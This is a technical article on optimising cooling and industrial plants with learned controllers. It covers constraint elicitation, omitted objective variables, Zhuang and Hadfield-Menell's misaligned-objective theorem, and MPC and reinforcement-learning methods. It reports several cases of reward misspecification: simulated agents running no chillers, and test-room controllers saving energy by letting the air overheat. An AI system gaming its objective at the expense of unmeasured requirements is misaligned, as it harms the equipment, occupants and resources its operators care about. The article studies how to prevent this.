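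A short horizon is a much bigger problem when the plant has storage. As *Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Design and Operation of Chiller and Thermal Energy Storage* (2026) explains, using stored cooling saves electricity now but may later raise costs or leave the building short of cooling. An optimiser that looks 15 minutes ahead would empty the tank at the first opportunity, because its objective gives no value to cold water left after 15 minutes.

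A discount factor, γ, can shorten the planning horizon without anyone intending it. The Darmstadt controller acts every three minutes. With an illustrative γ of 0.99 per step, a saving made 12 hours later, after 240 steps, would count for 9% of the same saving made now (0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.09). For it to count for 90%, γ would have to be about 0.9996. Franzoso and colleagues used a lower γ of 0.95, but their steps lasted an hour, so a saving 12 hours away still counted for 54%. Their plant also had to produce energy as the factory needed it, so there was little to gain from planning ahead.

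Lademann and colleagues trained the controller on seven-day periods to cover the daily cycle of electricity prices and the weekly cycle of production, but it never learned to store heat to exploit price changes. It kept the storage switched on constantly, alternating frequently between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. They attribute this mainly to the lack of forecasts among the controller's inputs, the weights in the reward and the discount factor. A long training period is of little use if the controller has no forecast of tomorrow's prices or if tomorrow's savings are heavily discounted.

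### Collecting the constraints

For the Google and Trane trial, the team ended up with 59 constraints on the actions and 24 on the observations, drawn from their earlier work and many discussions with Trane and the facility managers. The managers could tell whether a situation broke a limit, but they could not list every limit in advance and had never been asked to, let alone as inequalities.

Some of the limits were complicated once written out. One had this form:

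t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂))))

Here t₁ is a temperature, and the other symbols are a mixture of measurements and values chosen by the managers. Luo and colleagues do not explain the formula, but it makes sense as a sliding limit that requires colder water on hotter days, which is probably how an operator would describe it. Suppose o₁ is the outdoor temperature, and the water should be at 50 °F when it is 60 °F outside and at 42 °F when it is 80 °F outside. At 70 °F the target is halfway between, 46 °F. The formula adds a tolerance of 3 °F, giving a limit of 49 °F, and h₃ sets a ceiling that applies whatever the weather.

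The team also considered penalties for violating the observation constraints, since the managers would tolerate small violations, but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from anyone. With 24 constraints, a manager would have had to answer 24 questions such as "how many kilowatt-hours is one degree too warm worth?". The team therefore discarded any action that the model predicted would break a limit, and adjusted the limits by hand where this worked badly. Small violations were still tolerated during operation, because the existing rules took over only when a violation exceeded a set amount.

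Constraints that are each reasonable can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose one rule requires at least 1,000 gallons a minute for each running chiller, another allows only one pump at night, and a third keeps three chillers running. If the pump can deliver only 2,500 gallons a minute, no action can satisfy all three rules at night, because the chillers need 3,000. In the trial, the team noticed such conflicts when the system sometimes produced no action. They then traced which constraints conflicted and worked with Trane to decide which ones the plant needed.

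Other limits were too tight. Some were so strict that the existing controller broke them too. Comparing the two controllers' decisions also showed several cases where the existing controller took an action that the learning system would have chosen if the constraints had allowed it. The team relaxed those constraints. Keeping them would have reduced the saving without protecting anything the managers had protected before.

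Luo and colleagues found that some sensors reported in different units from the constants in the constraints. If the software compared only the numbers, a sensor reading of 12 °C (54 °F) would pass a maximum of 45 °F.

Engineers can find many of these faults before the optimiser takes control by checking a year of the plant's records against the draft constraints. They can count how often the existing controller broke each limit, and check whether, at each time step, some action would have satisfied all the limits together. If the plant broke a limit every week and nobody complained, either the limit is too tight or the plant had a problem that nobody noticed. Limits that the plant never came near are also worth reviewing, because the optimiser may well run the plant close to them. Checking the records will not reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down.

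## Finding what the objective leaves out

An optimiser is most likely to violate an unwritten requirement when meeting it uses the resource the objective is meant to save. Suppose a plant has two chillers and the building needs only one. Running the second uses extra energy, but it can then take over at once if the first fails. An energy objective includes the extra energy but not the value of having a backup ready, so the optimiser switches the second chiller off.

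Some omitted variables improve together with the objective. In a water-cooled plant, the energy the compressor uses ends up as heat in the cooling tower, so saving compressor energy also saves a little water. Others have no effect on the objective, so the optimiser may leave them at any value. If a plant has three identical pumps and needs only one, energy use is the same whichever one runs, so the optimiser may always run the same pump, which then wears out first.

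The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is bad if people care about one of those variables.

*Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind simulator in which learning systems earned more reward as a cooling plant used less power. The easiest tasks took no account of building or water temperatures, so the best policy was to run no chillers or, where the system controlled only the chiller's temperature, to set it as high as possible. When the choice was between one chiller and none, all three learning algorithms settled on none within about 100 training steps. The team designed these tasks as tests and expected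 the result. A harder task limited the temperature of the supplied water, which made the best policy one or two chillers, depending on the weather. Only one of the three algorithms learned that policy.

### The theorem on omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective is certain to end badly. Their argument has six premises:

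1. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The person's utility, U, rises with every attribute.
2. The world limits what is possible. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. At the limit, more of one attribute means less of another.
3. The objective includes only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and rises with each of those.
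4. The optimiser eventually brings the objective as close as possible to its highest feasible value, or raises it without end if there is no highest value.
5. For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.
6. At least one omitted attribute can fall very low before it reaches a floor.

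The first four premises are enough to prove a weaker theorem, that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Suppose one omitted attribute were still above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free some of the limited resource, which an attribute in the objective could use. The objective would then rise, so the state could not have been final.

With all six premises, the loss has no limit. For any level of utility, the person ends up at or below it if the floor is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that without the fifth premise, someone could write an incomplete objective that does not guarantee this loss.

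The harm usually comes after a period of improvement. "Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only the first two. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the objective includes.

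The same pattern appears in a hypothetical plant that starts with 50% spare cooling capacity. Each percentage point it gives up saves $2 an hour in energy, and the expected cost of failures is $200 an hour divided by the number of percentage points still spare.

| Spare capacity | Energy saved per hour | Expected cost of failures per hour | Net benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 | $4 | −$4 |
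| 20% | $60 | $10 | $50 |
| 10% | $80 | $20 | $60 |
| 5% | $90 | $40 | $50 |
| 2% | $96 | $100 | −$4 |
| 1% | $98 | $200 | −$102 |

An optimiser that counts only energy will cut spare capacity to the minimum the plant allows. A 10% minimum happens to give the owner the best result, but with a 2% minimum the optimiser reports a saving of $96 an hour while the owner is no better off than at the start.

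### The remedies

The first remedy is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, because nothing else the person cares about has changed. In the table, this would keep spare capacity at 50% and rule out the whole saving, including the part worth having. It also requires holding constant attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult.

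The second remedy is to change the objective as conditions change. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained by spending one more unit of the limited resource on it. At each review, people choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, and the optimiser improves those until the next review. In the invented plant, giving up a percentage point of spare capacity always saves $2. It also adds to the cost of failures, by about 8 cents when spare capacity is 50%, $2 when it is 10% and $8 when it is 5% (200 ÷ the square of the spare percentage). The objective should therefore be to save energy until spare capacity falls to 10%, and to protect spare capacity after that.

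This works only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources and moves slowly compared with the reviews. If it could destroy a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the only safe response would be to switch it off immediately. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but it requires the people involved to know every attribute and its sensitivity.

Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on the latest data. Retraining improves the predictions but doesn't change the objective, so it can't replace either remedy.

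### How far the theorem applies to a plant

A plant satisfies some of the premises better than others. Its objective certainly leaves things out, but many plants start with so much slack, such as the excess flow at Frontier, that trade-offs begin only after the first savings.

The fourth premise is too strong for most plant controllers. Every five minutes, the system in the Google and Trane trial sampled 100,000 permitted actions and chose among them using an imperfect model, so it probably did not reach the true minimum of energy use. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such limits can help. If an optimiser's capabilities are limited enough, some objective containing even a little information about people's real goals will improve on acting without that information. The result doesn't specify how limited the capabilities must be.

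The sixth premise fails in its extreme form because a plant has limits throughout. No chiller setpoint in the trial could go above 52 °F, a pump has a minimum speed, and interlocks stop a chiller that has lost its water flow. These limits cap the loss, so no single setting can cause the unlimited harm in the theorem. The loss can still be large, as the 2% and 1% rows of the table show.

Engineers install interlocks to prevent sudden failures that cause damage or injury, such as a chiller freezing or a pipe bursting. They do not normally install them for gradual problems, such as a building becoming damp or the town's reservoir running low.

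Bounds work least well for harm that accumulates. The trial's constraint let a chiller switch on or off at most once every two hours, which still allows six starts a day, or 2,190 a year, compared with 365 if the old rules started the chiller once each morning. Each start is within the limit, but together they could wear out the machine years early. A quantity that accumulates needs a limit on its total, such as the number of starts per month.

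### Water

Removing 1 MWh of heat in a cooling tower evaporates about 1.5 m³ of water. Suppose a plant can use either its towers or dry, air-cooled equipment, and the towers save 0.1 MWh of electricity for each MWh of heat. At $80 per MWh, that electricity is worth $8, so evaporation is cheaper until the price of water reaches:

electricity saved × electricity price ÷ water used = 0.1 × 80 ÷ 1.5 ≈ $5.3 per m³

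Below that price, a cost objective selects the towers every time. An energy objective selects them at any price.

*Beyond CO2 Emissions* (2023), a paper on the water that computing consumes, describes a further loss. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators have to flush out some of the remaining water and replace it. If they let the minerals reach four times their original concentration, they flush 1 m³ for every 3 m³ that evaporates. The towers then use a total of 2 m³ of water per MWh of heat, and the break-even price falls to $4.

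On these figures, a plant that removes 10 MW of heat uses 480 m³ of water a day and saves 24 MWh of electricity, worth $1,920. At an assumed water price of $2 per m³, the water costs $960, so the towers are cheaper. The result is the same when the reservoir is nearly empty, unless someone raises the water price. Hot, dry regions can have both the highest demand for cooling water and the least water to spare.

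Using less electricity also saves some water at a power station. But the station would have to consume 20 m³ per MWh to offset the plant's water consumption, and stations with cooling towers typically consume one to three. The station may also draw from a different river than the plant does.

A limit on daily water use protects the supply more directly than a price, and it can preserve most of the energy saving. Suppose evaporation saves 0.15 MWh per MWh of heat during the hotter half of the day and 0.05 during the cooler half. If the site may use only 240 m³ a day, half its previous use, the optimiser can evaporate water in the hotter hours and run the dry equipment in the cooler ones. This keeps three-quarters of the daily saving, or 18 of 24 MWh.

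The conflict depends on the plant having this choice. In the Google and Trane trial, the heat left through the towers whichever chillers were running, so a saving in compressor energy would have reduced evaporation slightly. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator of Frontier's cooling, built for testing learned controllers. The reward for the towers is minus the total power they use, with no term for water. The conflict may be largely absent here too, because the agents adjust only the temperature of the water leaving the towers, which probably changes fan power much more than evaporation. The paper therefore doesn't show that leaving out water caused harm. The omission is common, though. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) found that none of 28 control studies counted water withdrawal.

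A cost objective includes water at the wrong value, a case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not cover. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report that the philosopher Neth made this objection. They find conditions under which an objective that responds to every attribute, but is simpler than what people want, can also be catastrophic.

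In one of their examples, a system controls two railway switches. It values three of the four possible positions exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash. Optimisation therefore leads to the crash, even though the system values 75% of the positions correctly. The result shows that such an objective can exist, but not how likely it is. The example also gives the system control of the interlocking, which on a real railway would block the fourth position. A plant's interlocks should likewise stay outside the optimiser's control.

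Cross and colleagues favour designs that optimise less hard, such as a quantilizer, which selects from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best. With 100,000 candidate actions, a plant controller could pick at random from the top 1,000. If an error affected only a handful of actions, the controller would be less likely to choose one of them. This would do little to save water, because nearly all of the 1,000 cheapest actions would probably use the towers.

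### Other variables that plants leave out

Equipment wear is the best documented of these. Starting a large motor draws several times its normal current, which heats the windings, and the bearings run briefly without a full film of oil. An energy objective includes the electricity saved by stopping a machine but not this damage. In Darmstadt, the learned controller shortened the runs of the heat and power units. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a study of an Australian university, addresses wear through the reward. The controller receives a large negative reward until it has met the hard constraints in order of importance, and power consumption has the lowest priority. Other terms discourage frequent switching and favour running fewer chillers. Favouring fewer chillers could worsen another omitted variable, since a plant with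 fewer machines running has less cover if one fails.

Spare capacity is easy to lose because its value rarely appears in the data. Luo and colleagues mention redundancy as one reason why large plants have several chillers, towers and pumps. A month of their training data contained about 10,000 examples, but if a chiller fails once every two years on average, there is a 96% chance that a given month includes no failure. Data from such a month contain no evidence that running a second chiller is useful. Any plant that measures only energy could plausibly lose spare capacity this way, though a rule that always keeps enough machines running removes most of the risk.

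Humidity depends on the temperature of the chilled water. Moisture condenses on a cooling coil only if the coil is colder than the dew point of the air, which is about 16 °C for a room at 24 °C and 60% relative humidity. Water at 7 °C dries this air well, but water at 11 °C, the top of the range in the trial, warms as it passes through the coil, so part of the coil may be too warm to remove moisture. The room can stay at 24 °C while it slowly becomes damp, and a thermostat will not detect the change. This harm is plausible, and a humidity limit in the most humid rooms would prevent it.

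An energy objective can also leave out fresh air. On a hot day, cooling outdoor air takes more energy than recirculating indoor air, so an optimiser that controls the air dampers would tend to close them. Carbon dioxide and other pollutants from people and furnishings would then build up. The system in the trial had no dampers to close, but the harm is again plausible for a controller that runs the whole building. A carbon dioxide limit like the one in Skogestad's cow barn would guard against it.

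In a factory, the objective may leave out a property of the product, such as the strength of cement. Cement kilns run at about 1,450 °C, and a slightly cooler kiln burns less fuel. If a plant has always run near that temperature, it has no data on cement made at lower temperatures, so a quality model has to extrapolate. The standard strength test takes 28 days. An optimiser that acts every five minutes would make 8,064 decisions before the first result came back, and the plant might already have sold the cement. This example is hypothetical but plausible. An engineer could prevent the problem by keeping the optimiser within the range of conditions that the laboratory has tested.

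Local pollutants can rise while carbon dioxide falls. A hotter flame can make an engine more efficient, but it also forms more nitrogen oxides. Supplying a boiler with less air reduces the heat lost through the chimney, but too little air leaves carbon monoxide in the exhaust. A factory that makes more of its own electricity from gas because grid prices are high moves the exhaust from a distant power station to its own neighbourhood. These mechanisms are well understood, but harm from a learned controller through any of them is plausible but undocumented. Large sites often have emission limits in their permits, which engineers can copy into the constraints. Small boilers may lack the continuous measurements needed to apply such limits.

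The operators' time and skill are harder to measure. Google's operators found the early recommendations too much work to carry out, and an objective that counted only cooling energy left out that work. Direct control removes it, but operators who no longer adjust the plant get less practice and may lose skills they need most when the optimiser fails. A manager can check for this by having the operators run the plant without the optimiser for a few hours each month.

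### A procedure for finding omissions

Engineers can start with the existing control logic, because old rules often prevent problems that their authors never wrote down. A rule that keeps two pumps running on winter nights may look wasteful but stop a pipe from freezing. For each rule that the optimiser will replace, someone should find out who added it, when, and what had gone wrong. If nobody remembers, the engineers can keep the rule as a constraint at first and relax it later while watching the plant. They should not keep every rule permanently, because some old limits will prove too tight, as in the trial.

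Maintenance staff know which machines fail and what the plant was doing beforehand. Safety staff know about hazards that don't show up in the energy data. For example, a cooling tower that stands idle for a week holds still, warm water in which *Legionella* bacteria can multiply. Interviews should use concrete cases, since the managers in the trial found it easier to recognise a bad situation than to list limits. An engineer can run the optimiser on a simulated hot day, print the hourly settings and ask what would worry a technician who found the plant running that way.

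The next step is to take each setting to the end of its range and ask what might go wrong. The table lists possible problems for five settings from the trial, each at the extreme that is likely to save energy somewhere in the plant.

| Setting at its extreme | Energy it saves | What might suffer | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilled water at 52 °F (11 °C) | Compressor | Humidity | Humidity in the dampest rooms |
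| One chiller running | Base power of the others | Cover if it fails | Load the plant could not meet after a failure |
| Tower water at 40 °F (4 °C) | Compressor | Lubrication, because some chillers need a minimum pressure difference to return their oil | Oil pressure and low-oil alarms |
| Condenser water at 700 gallons (2,650 litres) a minute | Pumps | Heat transfer, because dirt settles in slow water | Temperature difference between refrigerant and water |
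| Chilled water pressure at 12.5 psi (86 kPa) | Pumps | Cooling in the farthest rooms | Temperature in those rooms |

Combinations of settings need the same treatment. Raising the chilled-water temperature or lowering the pressure may be acceptable alone, but doing both sends less water, at a higher temperature, to the farthest rooms.

These methods will miss some omissions, so the plant should also record variables that the objective doesn't include. Water use, machine starts, humidity, complaints and manual overrides are inexpensive to record. Before the optimiser starts, the engineers should note the normal values of these variables, adjusted for weather and load, and agree how large a change will lead to a review. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away a rise in water use when the energy figures look good.

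In the trial, safety checks in the building's own control system could change the optimiser's action before it reached the equipment. Each change means that the control system has a limit the optimiser lacks, or that their limits differ and one is wrong. Recording these changes also matters for training, because a model trained on the requested action instead of the one carried out will learn the wrong effect.

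After an unexpected result, the engineers should decide whether the variable involved needs a hard limit, a penalty or a limit on its total. They should then check the extremes again, because a new constraint can move the problem elsewhere. If they limit chiller starts, for instance, the optimiser may leave a chiller running all night at an inefficient load, or switch the pumps more often.

### Whether hazard reviews already cover this

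An experienced plant engineer may find none of this new. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen with more flow, less flow, no flow, or a temperature that is too high or low. Many companies also require a formal review before anyone changes the control logic. The check of extremes above is much the same as a HAZOP, so if a plant has a thorough, recent one, much of the work is already done.

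The reply is mostly right about sudden accidents. It is weaker for water, wear and skill, because a HAZOP looks for deviations from the intended operation, and the optimiser changes the intended operation itself. If the optimiser chooses a setting that doubles daily water use and every reading stays within its limits, the plant is still operating as intended.

Search also makes old gaps in a plant's limits more important. A rule-based controller uses only a small part of the range that its limits allow, so a missing limit elsewhere may do no harm for twenty years. The system in the trial compared 100,000 actions every five minutes and chose among them by predicted energy use. If the plant would use less energy in a region without a needed limit, this kind of search is likely to find that region.

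Daily retraining makes changes harder to review. When an engineer rewrites a rule, the new version goes to a reviewer, but a model that retrains overnight may behave differently the next morning without anyone editing it. Reviewing every version would be impractical. A plant can instead review the limits that every version must operate within, and repeat the review whenever someone widens a limit, adds a setting or changes the objective.

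## Choosing an optimisation method

Once engineers have written down the objective and the limits, they have to choose how the optimiser will find settings. Every method needs a way to predict what the plant would do under settings it is not currently using. These predictions can come from the plant's records, experiments on the plant or a simulation, and each source has its own drawbacks and risks.

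The names of the methods overlap. Luo and colleagues call their system reinforcement learning, and Lazic and colleagues use the same term for a controller that most plant engineers would call MPC. A buyer should therefore ask where a system's predictions come from and how it handles limits.

### A learned predictor with search

The system in the Google and Trane trial predicts the results of many possible settings and picks one. It makes these predictions with a neural network that has 62 inputs, the 50 sensor readings and the 12 settings. The network's 25 outputs are the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and, for each of the 24 limits on readings, the highest or lowest value the sensor will reach in that time. During training, the software adjusts the network to bring its predictions for each moment in the data closer to what happened in the following 15 minutes.

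Luo and colleagues trained ten of these networks on the same data, each with different initial random weights and a different order of examples. The networks' predictions tend to be similar for situations common in the data and to differ for rare ones, so the standard deviation of the predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty. The team retrained the networks every day.

Every five minutes, the system makes a decision in these steps:

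1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the action constraints. Most are close to the current settings, and a few are far away.
2. The networks predict the power and the limited readings for each combination.
3. The software moves each predicted reading one standard deviation towards its limit and removes every action that would then break one. If no action is left, the existing rules take over.
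4. It adds one standard deviation to the predicted power of each remaining action and picks the action with the lowest total.
5. In 5% of decisions it explores instead. It subtracts the standard deviation from the predicted power and picks an action at random, with better odds for lower totals.

In the following invented example, the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F. Action A keeps the current settings, B switches off a pump, and C makes the chilled water warmer. SD stands for standard deviation.

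| Action | Predicted power | SD | Power + SD | Predicted water temperature | SD | Temperature + SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 kW | 5 kW | 405 kW | 44.0 °F | 0.5 °F | 44.5 °F |
| B | 390 kW | 25 kW | 415 kW | 43.8 °F | 0.6 °F | 44.4 °F |
| C | 370 kW | 8 kW | 378 kW | 44.7 °F | 0.6 °F | 45.3 °F |

C would use the least power, but the software removes it because its temperature of 45.3 °F is over the limit. B has a lower predicted power than A, but the networks' predictions for B vary so much that the software chooses A. After adjusting for that variation, A comes to 405 kW and B to 415 kW.

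If this is one of the exploring decisions, the totals are 395 kW for A and 365 kW for B. Luo and colleagues make the chance of picking an action proportional to e^(−0.01 × total), which gives B a 57% chance if the totals are in kilowatts. Suppose the system tries B and the plant draws 415 kW. Five minutes of that wastes 1.25 kWh compared with A. If the plant draws only 375 kW, the system can save 25 kW whenever similar conditions return, once its networks are retrained. The system explores in 5% of its 288 daily decisions, or about 14 times a day, and every action it tries has passed the same cautious check on the limits.

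One standard deviation is a thin margin. If the prediction errors followed a normal distribution, an action predicted to land exactly one standard deviation inside a limit would break it about 16% of the time. That rate is tolerable if breaking the limit only makes water slightly too warm. A limit that protects equipment or people needs a wider margin and an interlock that doesn't depend on the prediction.

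The ten networks can also agree and all be wrong. The old rules had rarely changed some of the settings, so a network could predict the recorded energy use well from the weather and the load alone. Luo and colleagues found that their networks often did this. If none of the ten networks uses the pump settings, all of them will predict that switching a pump off makes no difference, and the uncertainty penalty will be close to zero.

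The team found the fault by changing one input setting at a time and comparing the change in the model's prediction with what the cooling engineers expected. For example, going from two chillers to one at low load should reduce the predicted energy use. They collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the model's errors on them into one score, which became the main test of whether to deploy a new model.

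Several changes improved the score. The team cut the sensor inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and selected inputs separately for each group of predictions. The model still failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, so they trained it only on data from the learning system's own operation and discarded about ten times as much data from operation under the old rules. Some of the input changes made the average prediction error worse. Ullah and colleagues find that studies of data centres rarely connect prediction accuracy with the energy saved, and this case shows that one can improve without the other.

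This method needs no simulator, and engineers can look up why the system rejected an action. But it needs live experiments, and a plant produces only about 300 examples a day. The facility manager expects the system to perform as well as the old rules within a few weeks. Each added setting also multiplies the number of combinations. Luo and colleagues could not test which parts of their design mattered, because each comparison would have needed its own long run.

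### Model predictive control

MPC chooses a sequence of settings, which matters when the equipment can change only gradually. Suppose the air in front of some servers is at 24.6 °C and must not exceed 25 °C. In each time step, the servers warm it by 0.6 °C, and every 10 percentage points of fan speed cool it by 0.2 °C. The fan is at 10% and can change by at most 10 points per step.

A controller that plans only one step ahead can leave the fan at 10%, because the air will reach 25.0 °C. In the next step it can raise the fan only to 20%, and the air reaches 25.2 °C. A controller that plans two steps ahead raises the fan to 20% immediately, so the temperature is 24.8 °C after one step and 25.0 °C after two. It can then hold 25.0 °C with the fan at 30%.

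Replanning after every step corrects for many small errors in the model. If the air turns out to be 24.9 °C instead of 24.8 °C, the controller raises the fan to 30% one step earlier.

Lazic and colleagues applied the method to the air-cooling units of a Google data centre in 2018, using a linear model:

x[t] = Σ Aₖx[t−k] + Σ Bₖu[t−k] + Cd[t−1], summed over k = 1 to 5

Here x holds the temperatures and air pressures, u holds the fan speeds and valve openings, and d holds what the controller cannot change, mainly the servers' power and the temperature of the incoming water. Each step lasts 30 seconds, so the prediction uses data from the previous two and a half minutes. Training finds the numbers in A, B and C.

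There would be far too many of these numbers to learn in a few hours if every fan could affect every sensor. Lazic and colleagues let each reading depend only on nearby equipment, and because the rows of servers repeat, they used the same numbers for every row with the same layout. Three hours of random changes were then enough to learn them, whereas the usual controls for a new server floor take weeks to set up.

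Every 30 seconds, the controller solved for about 1,200 future fan and valve settings. Its objective added the squared distance of each temperature and pressure from its target to the squared effort of the fans and valves. The controller had hard limits on the range and rate of change of each setting, but only penalties for temperatures that missed their targets. Other versions of model predictive control (MPC) also put hard limits on the predicted readings.

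The team also tested a model trained on three hours in which the controller always applied the best settings according to its current model, instead of making random changes. Running the plant with that model cost 18–31% more than with the model trained on random changes. Each test lasted about a day, but the difference appeared in all four combinations of high and low server load and water temperature. A controller that always applies its current best guess collects little evidence about the alternatives, which is also why the Google and Trane system explores.

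Luo and colleagues preferred reinforcement learning to MPC partly because they thought MPC needs a detailed physical model of every building. Lazic and colleagues used MPC without one, starting from a model that predicted no change and then fitting it to data. The objection is more convincing for a chiller plant, where starting a machine changes the plant's behaviour abruptly and a single linear model fits badly. Lazic and colleagues suggest a mixture of linear models as the most promising improvement, since a neural network would probably need more than a few hours of experiments.

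Planning depends on an accurate forecast. The controller's plan treated server load as constant throughout, which is reasonable for a few minutes but not for a day. Jadhav and Liu cite a finding by Maasoumy and colleagues (2014) that simple rules outperform MPC once the model's uncertainty exceeds about 67%. For Frontier, Jadhav and Liu fitted heat and pump equations to a year of records and used a standard gradient-based optimiser instead of a learned controller. The optimiser changes the settings step by step in the direction that lowers energy use. This approach is the easiest to check when a few equations describe the plant well.

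### Reinforcement learning in a simulator

In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a neural network is the policy and chooses the settings directly, without a search. At the start of training, it acts almost at random. For each action, the simulator calculates the next readings and the reward. The algorithm adjusts the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely, and the process repeats over many simulated days. The finished policy can react in a fraction of a second and can learn to accept a cost now for a larger saving later.

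*Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes such a policy, trained at IBM on a data centre simulated in EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator. The policy did 22% better than EnergyPlus's built-in controller, but only in the simulation.

The training has to happen in a simulator, where failures do no damage, because an untrained policy makes too many mistakes. According to *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025), reinforcement learning without supervised exploration often severely breaks a data centre's service limits before the policy stabilises.

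Elsheikh, Ortmanns and colleagues (2023) point out that a detailed process simulator can supply data that the real plant lacks, but that making it accurate takes work. Luo and colleagues consider this work hard to justify for an older building unless it is getting major new equipment anyway.

An inaccurate simulator can turn a predicted saving into a loss, as happened with the heating network in Darmstadt. Ullah and colleagues conclude that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployed systems.

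A policy network is normally trained to respect limits through penalties in the reward. Software can block a forbidden setting after the policy has chosen it, but checking a limit on a future reading requires a separate prediction model. Luo and colleagues decided against a policy network partly because getting one network to respect dozens of interacting limits would have meant carefully tuning the penalties against one another.

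### Reinforcement learning from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on the plant's records, without a simulator or experiments. Its main danger is that the algorithm has to score actions nobody has tried.

Suppose a data centre has always run its fans between 60% and 80% speed. In the records, slower fans use less power and the servers stay cool. A network that extends this trend to 30% will predict a large saving and no overheating. One attempt at 30% would correct this mistake in live training, but offline training never tries that speed, so the policy learns to choose it because it has the highest predicted score.

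Searching many actions makes this worse, because the action with the best predicted score is often the one whose benefit is most overestimated. If 100,000 equally good actions had independent prediction errors with a standard deviation of 10 kW, the one with the best prediction would look about 44 kW better than it really was. Real errors are less independent because similar actions get similar predictions, so the effect is smaller but in the same direction.

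Many algorithms then spread the error backwards in time. They calculate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

value now = reward + γ × value of the best next action

If a method overestimates the value of an untried action by 30 points and γ is 0.99, it overestimates the step before by 29.7 points and the step ten decisions before by about 27. The Google and Trane networks don't pass errors back this way because they are trained on the energy the plant actually used over the following 15 minutes. Their predictions for an untried setting can still be wrong, which is why the uncertainty penalty matters.

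Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked on this problem in a commercial data centre in China that serves a large video-sharing website. They had 20 months of records for one server room and 15 months for another, totalling about 320,000 samples. The policy controlled the fan speed and water valve of up to 11 air-cooling units per room, so it had up to 22 settings to choose.

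During training, the policy scored well if its actions had a high predicted value, stayed close to the recorded actions, and passed a consistency test. For the test, one model predicts how the room will change in the next step, and another predicts the same change backwards from the result. If the two predictions aren't equal and opposite, the proposed action probably falls outside what the models learned from the records. A policy that only imitates the old controller cannot improve on it. Zhan and colleagues adjusted how closely the policy had to follow the recorded actions and found that moderately relaxing this requirement could save more energy.

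The temperature limit was a penalty, calculated for each sensor in the cold aisle, where the servers draw in their air:

penalty = weight × ln(1 + e^(temperature − limit))

Before weighting, the penalty is 0.13 at 2 °C below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.1 at 2 °C above it. The policy therefore had a reason to keep some distance from the limit, unlike the controller at the metalworking company. The software also averaged each new output with the previous four. If the policy raised a fan from 40% to 60%, the fan went to 44% first and reached 60% only 20 minutes later. Averaging protects the equipment from sudden changes but slows the response to a jump in the load.

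The operator first allowed the policy to control four units in each room, then six, then all of them. Zhan and colleagues observed no violation of the 25 °C cold-aisle limit in more than 2,000 hours of operation. The reported savings of 14–21% are reductions in their efficiency measure, the energy used by the air-cooling units divided by the energy used by the servers. This ratio fell from about 4.4% to 3.4–3.7% in one room and from 6.0% to 4.9–5.2% in the other.

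The percentages cover only the air-cooling units, not the chillers, towers and pumps that supply their cold water, although the paper describes them as savings in the data centre's cooling system. With all units under its control, the policy saved about 5 kW in one room and 7 kW in the other, roughly 1% of the servers' power. It tended to run the fans more slowly and open the water valves slightly wider, which could shift some work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues checked for this and found no noticeable change in the chilled water's temperature or its pumps' speed, but neither is a measure of the chillers' energy use.

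The comparison is also weaker than 2,000 hours might suggest, because the periods were selected for similar server loads and the largest savings come from comparing runs in October and November with a few hours of the old controllers in early May. In a longer test in June and July, each controller in turn ran four units for two weeks. The learned policy was more efficient at every server load, so a real saving is likely, though the exact percentage is less certain.

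Zhan and colleagues built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit to compare their policy with other algorithms. Two of the other learned controllers saved energy by letting the air get too warm. Zhan and colleagues' policy kept the temperature within the limit and was more efficient than MPC. However, one advantage of MPC in Lazic and colleagues' work was that it coordinated dozens of cooling units, which could not be tested in a room with only one.

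### Surrogate models of process simulations

Chemical companies often have detailed simulations of their processes, but these can be too slow to use while the plant is running. Engineers can instead run the simulation in advance for many feeds and settings, train a fast surrogate model on the results, and use that model to search for better settings whenever conditions change.

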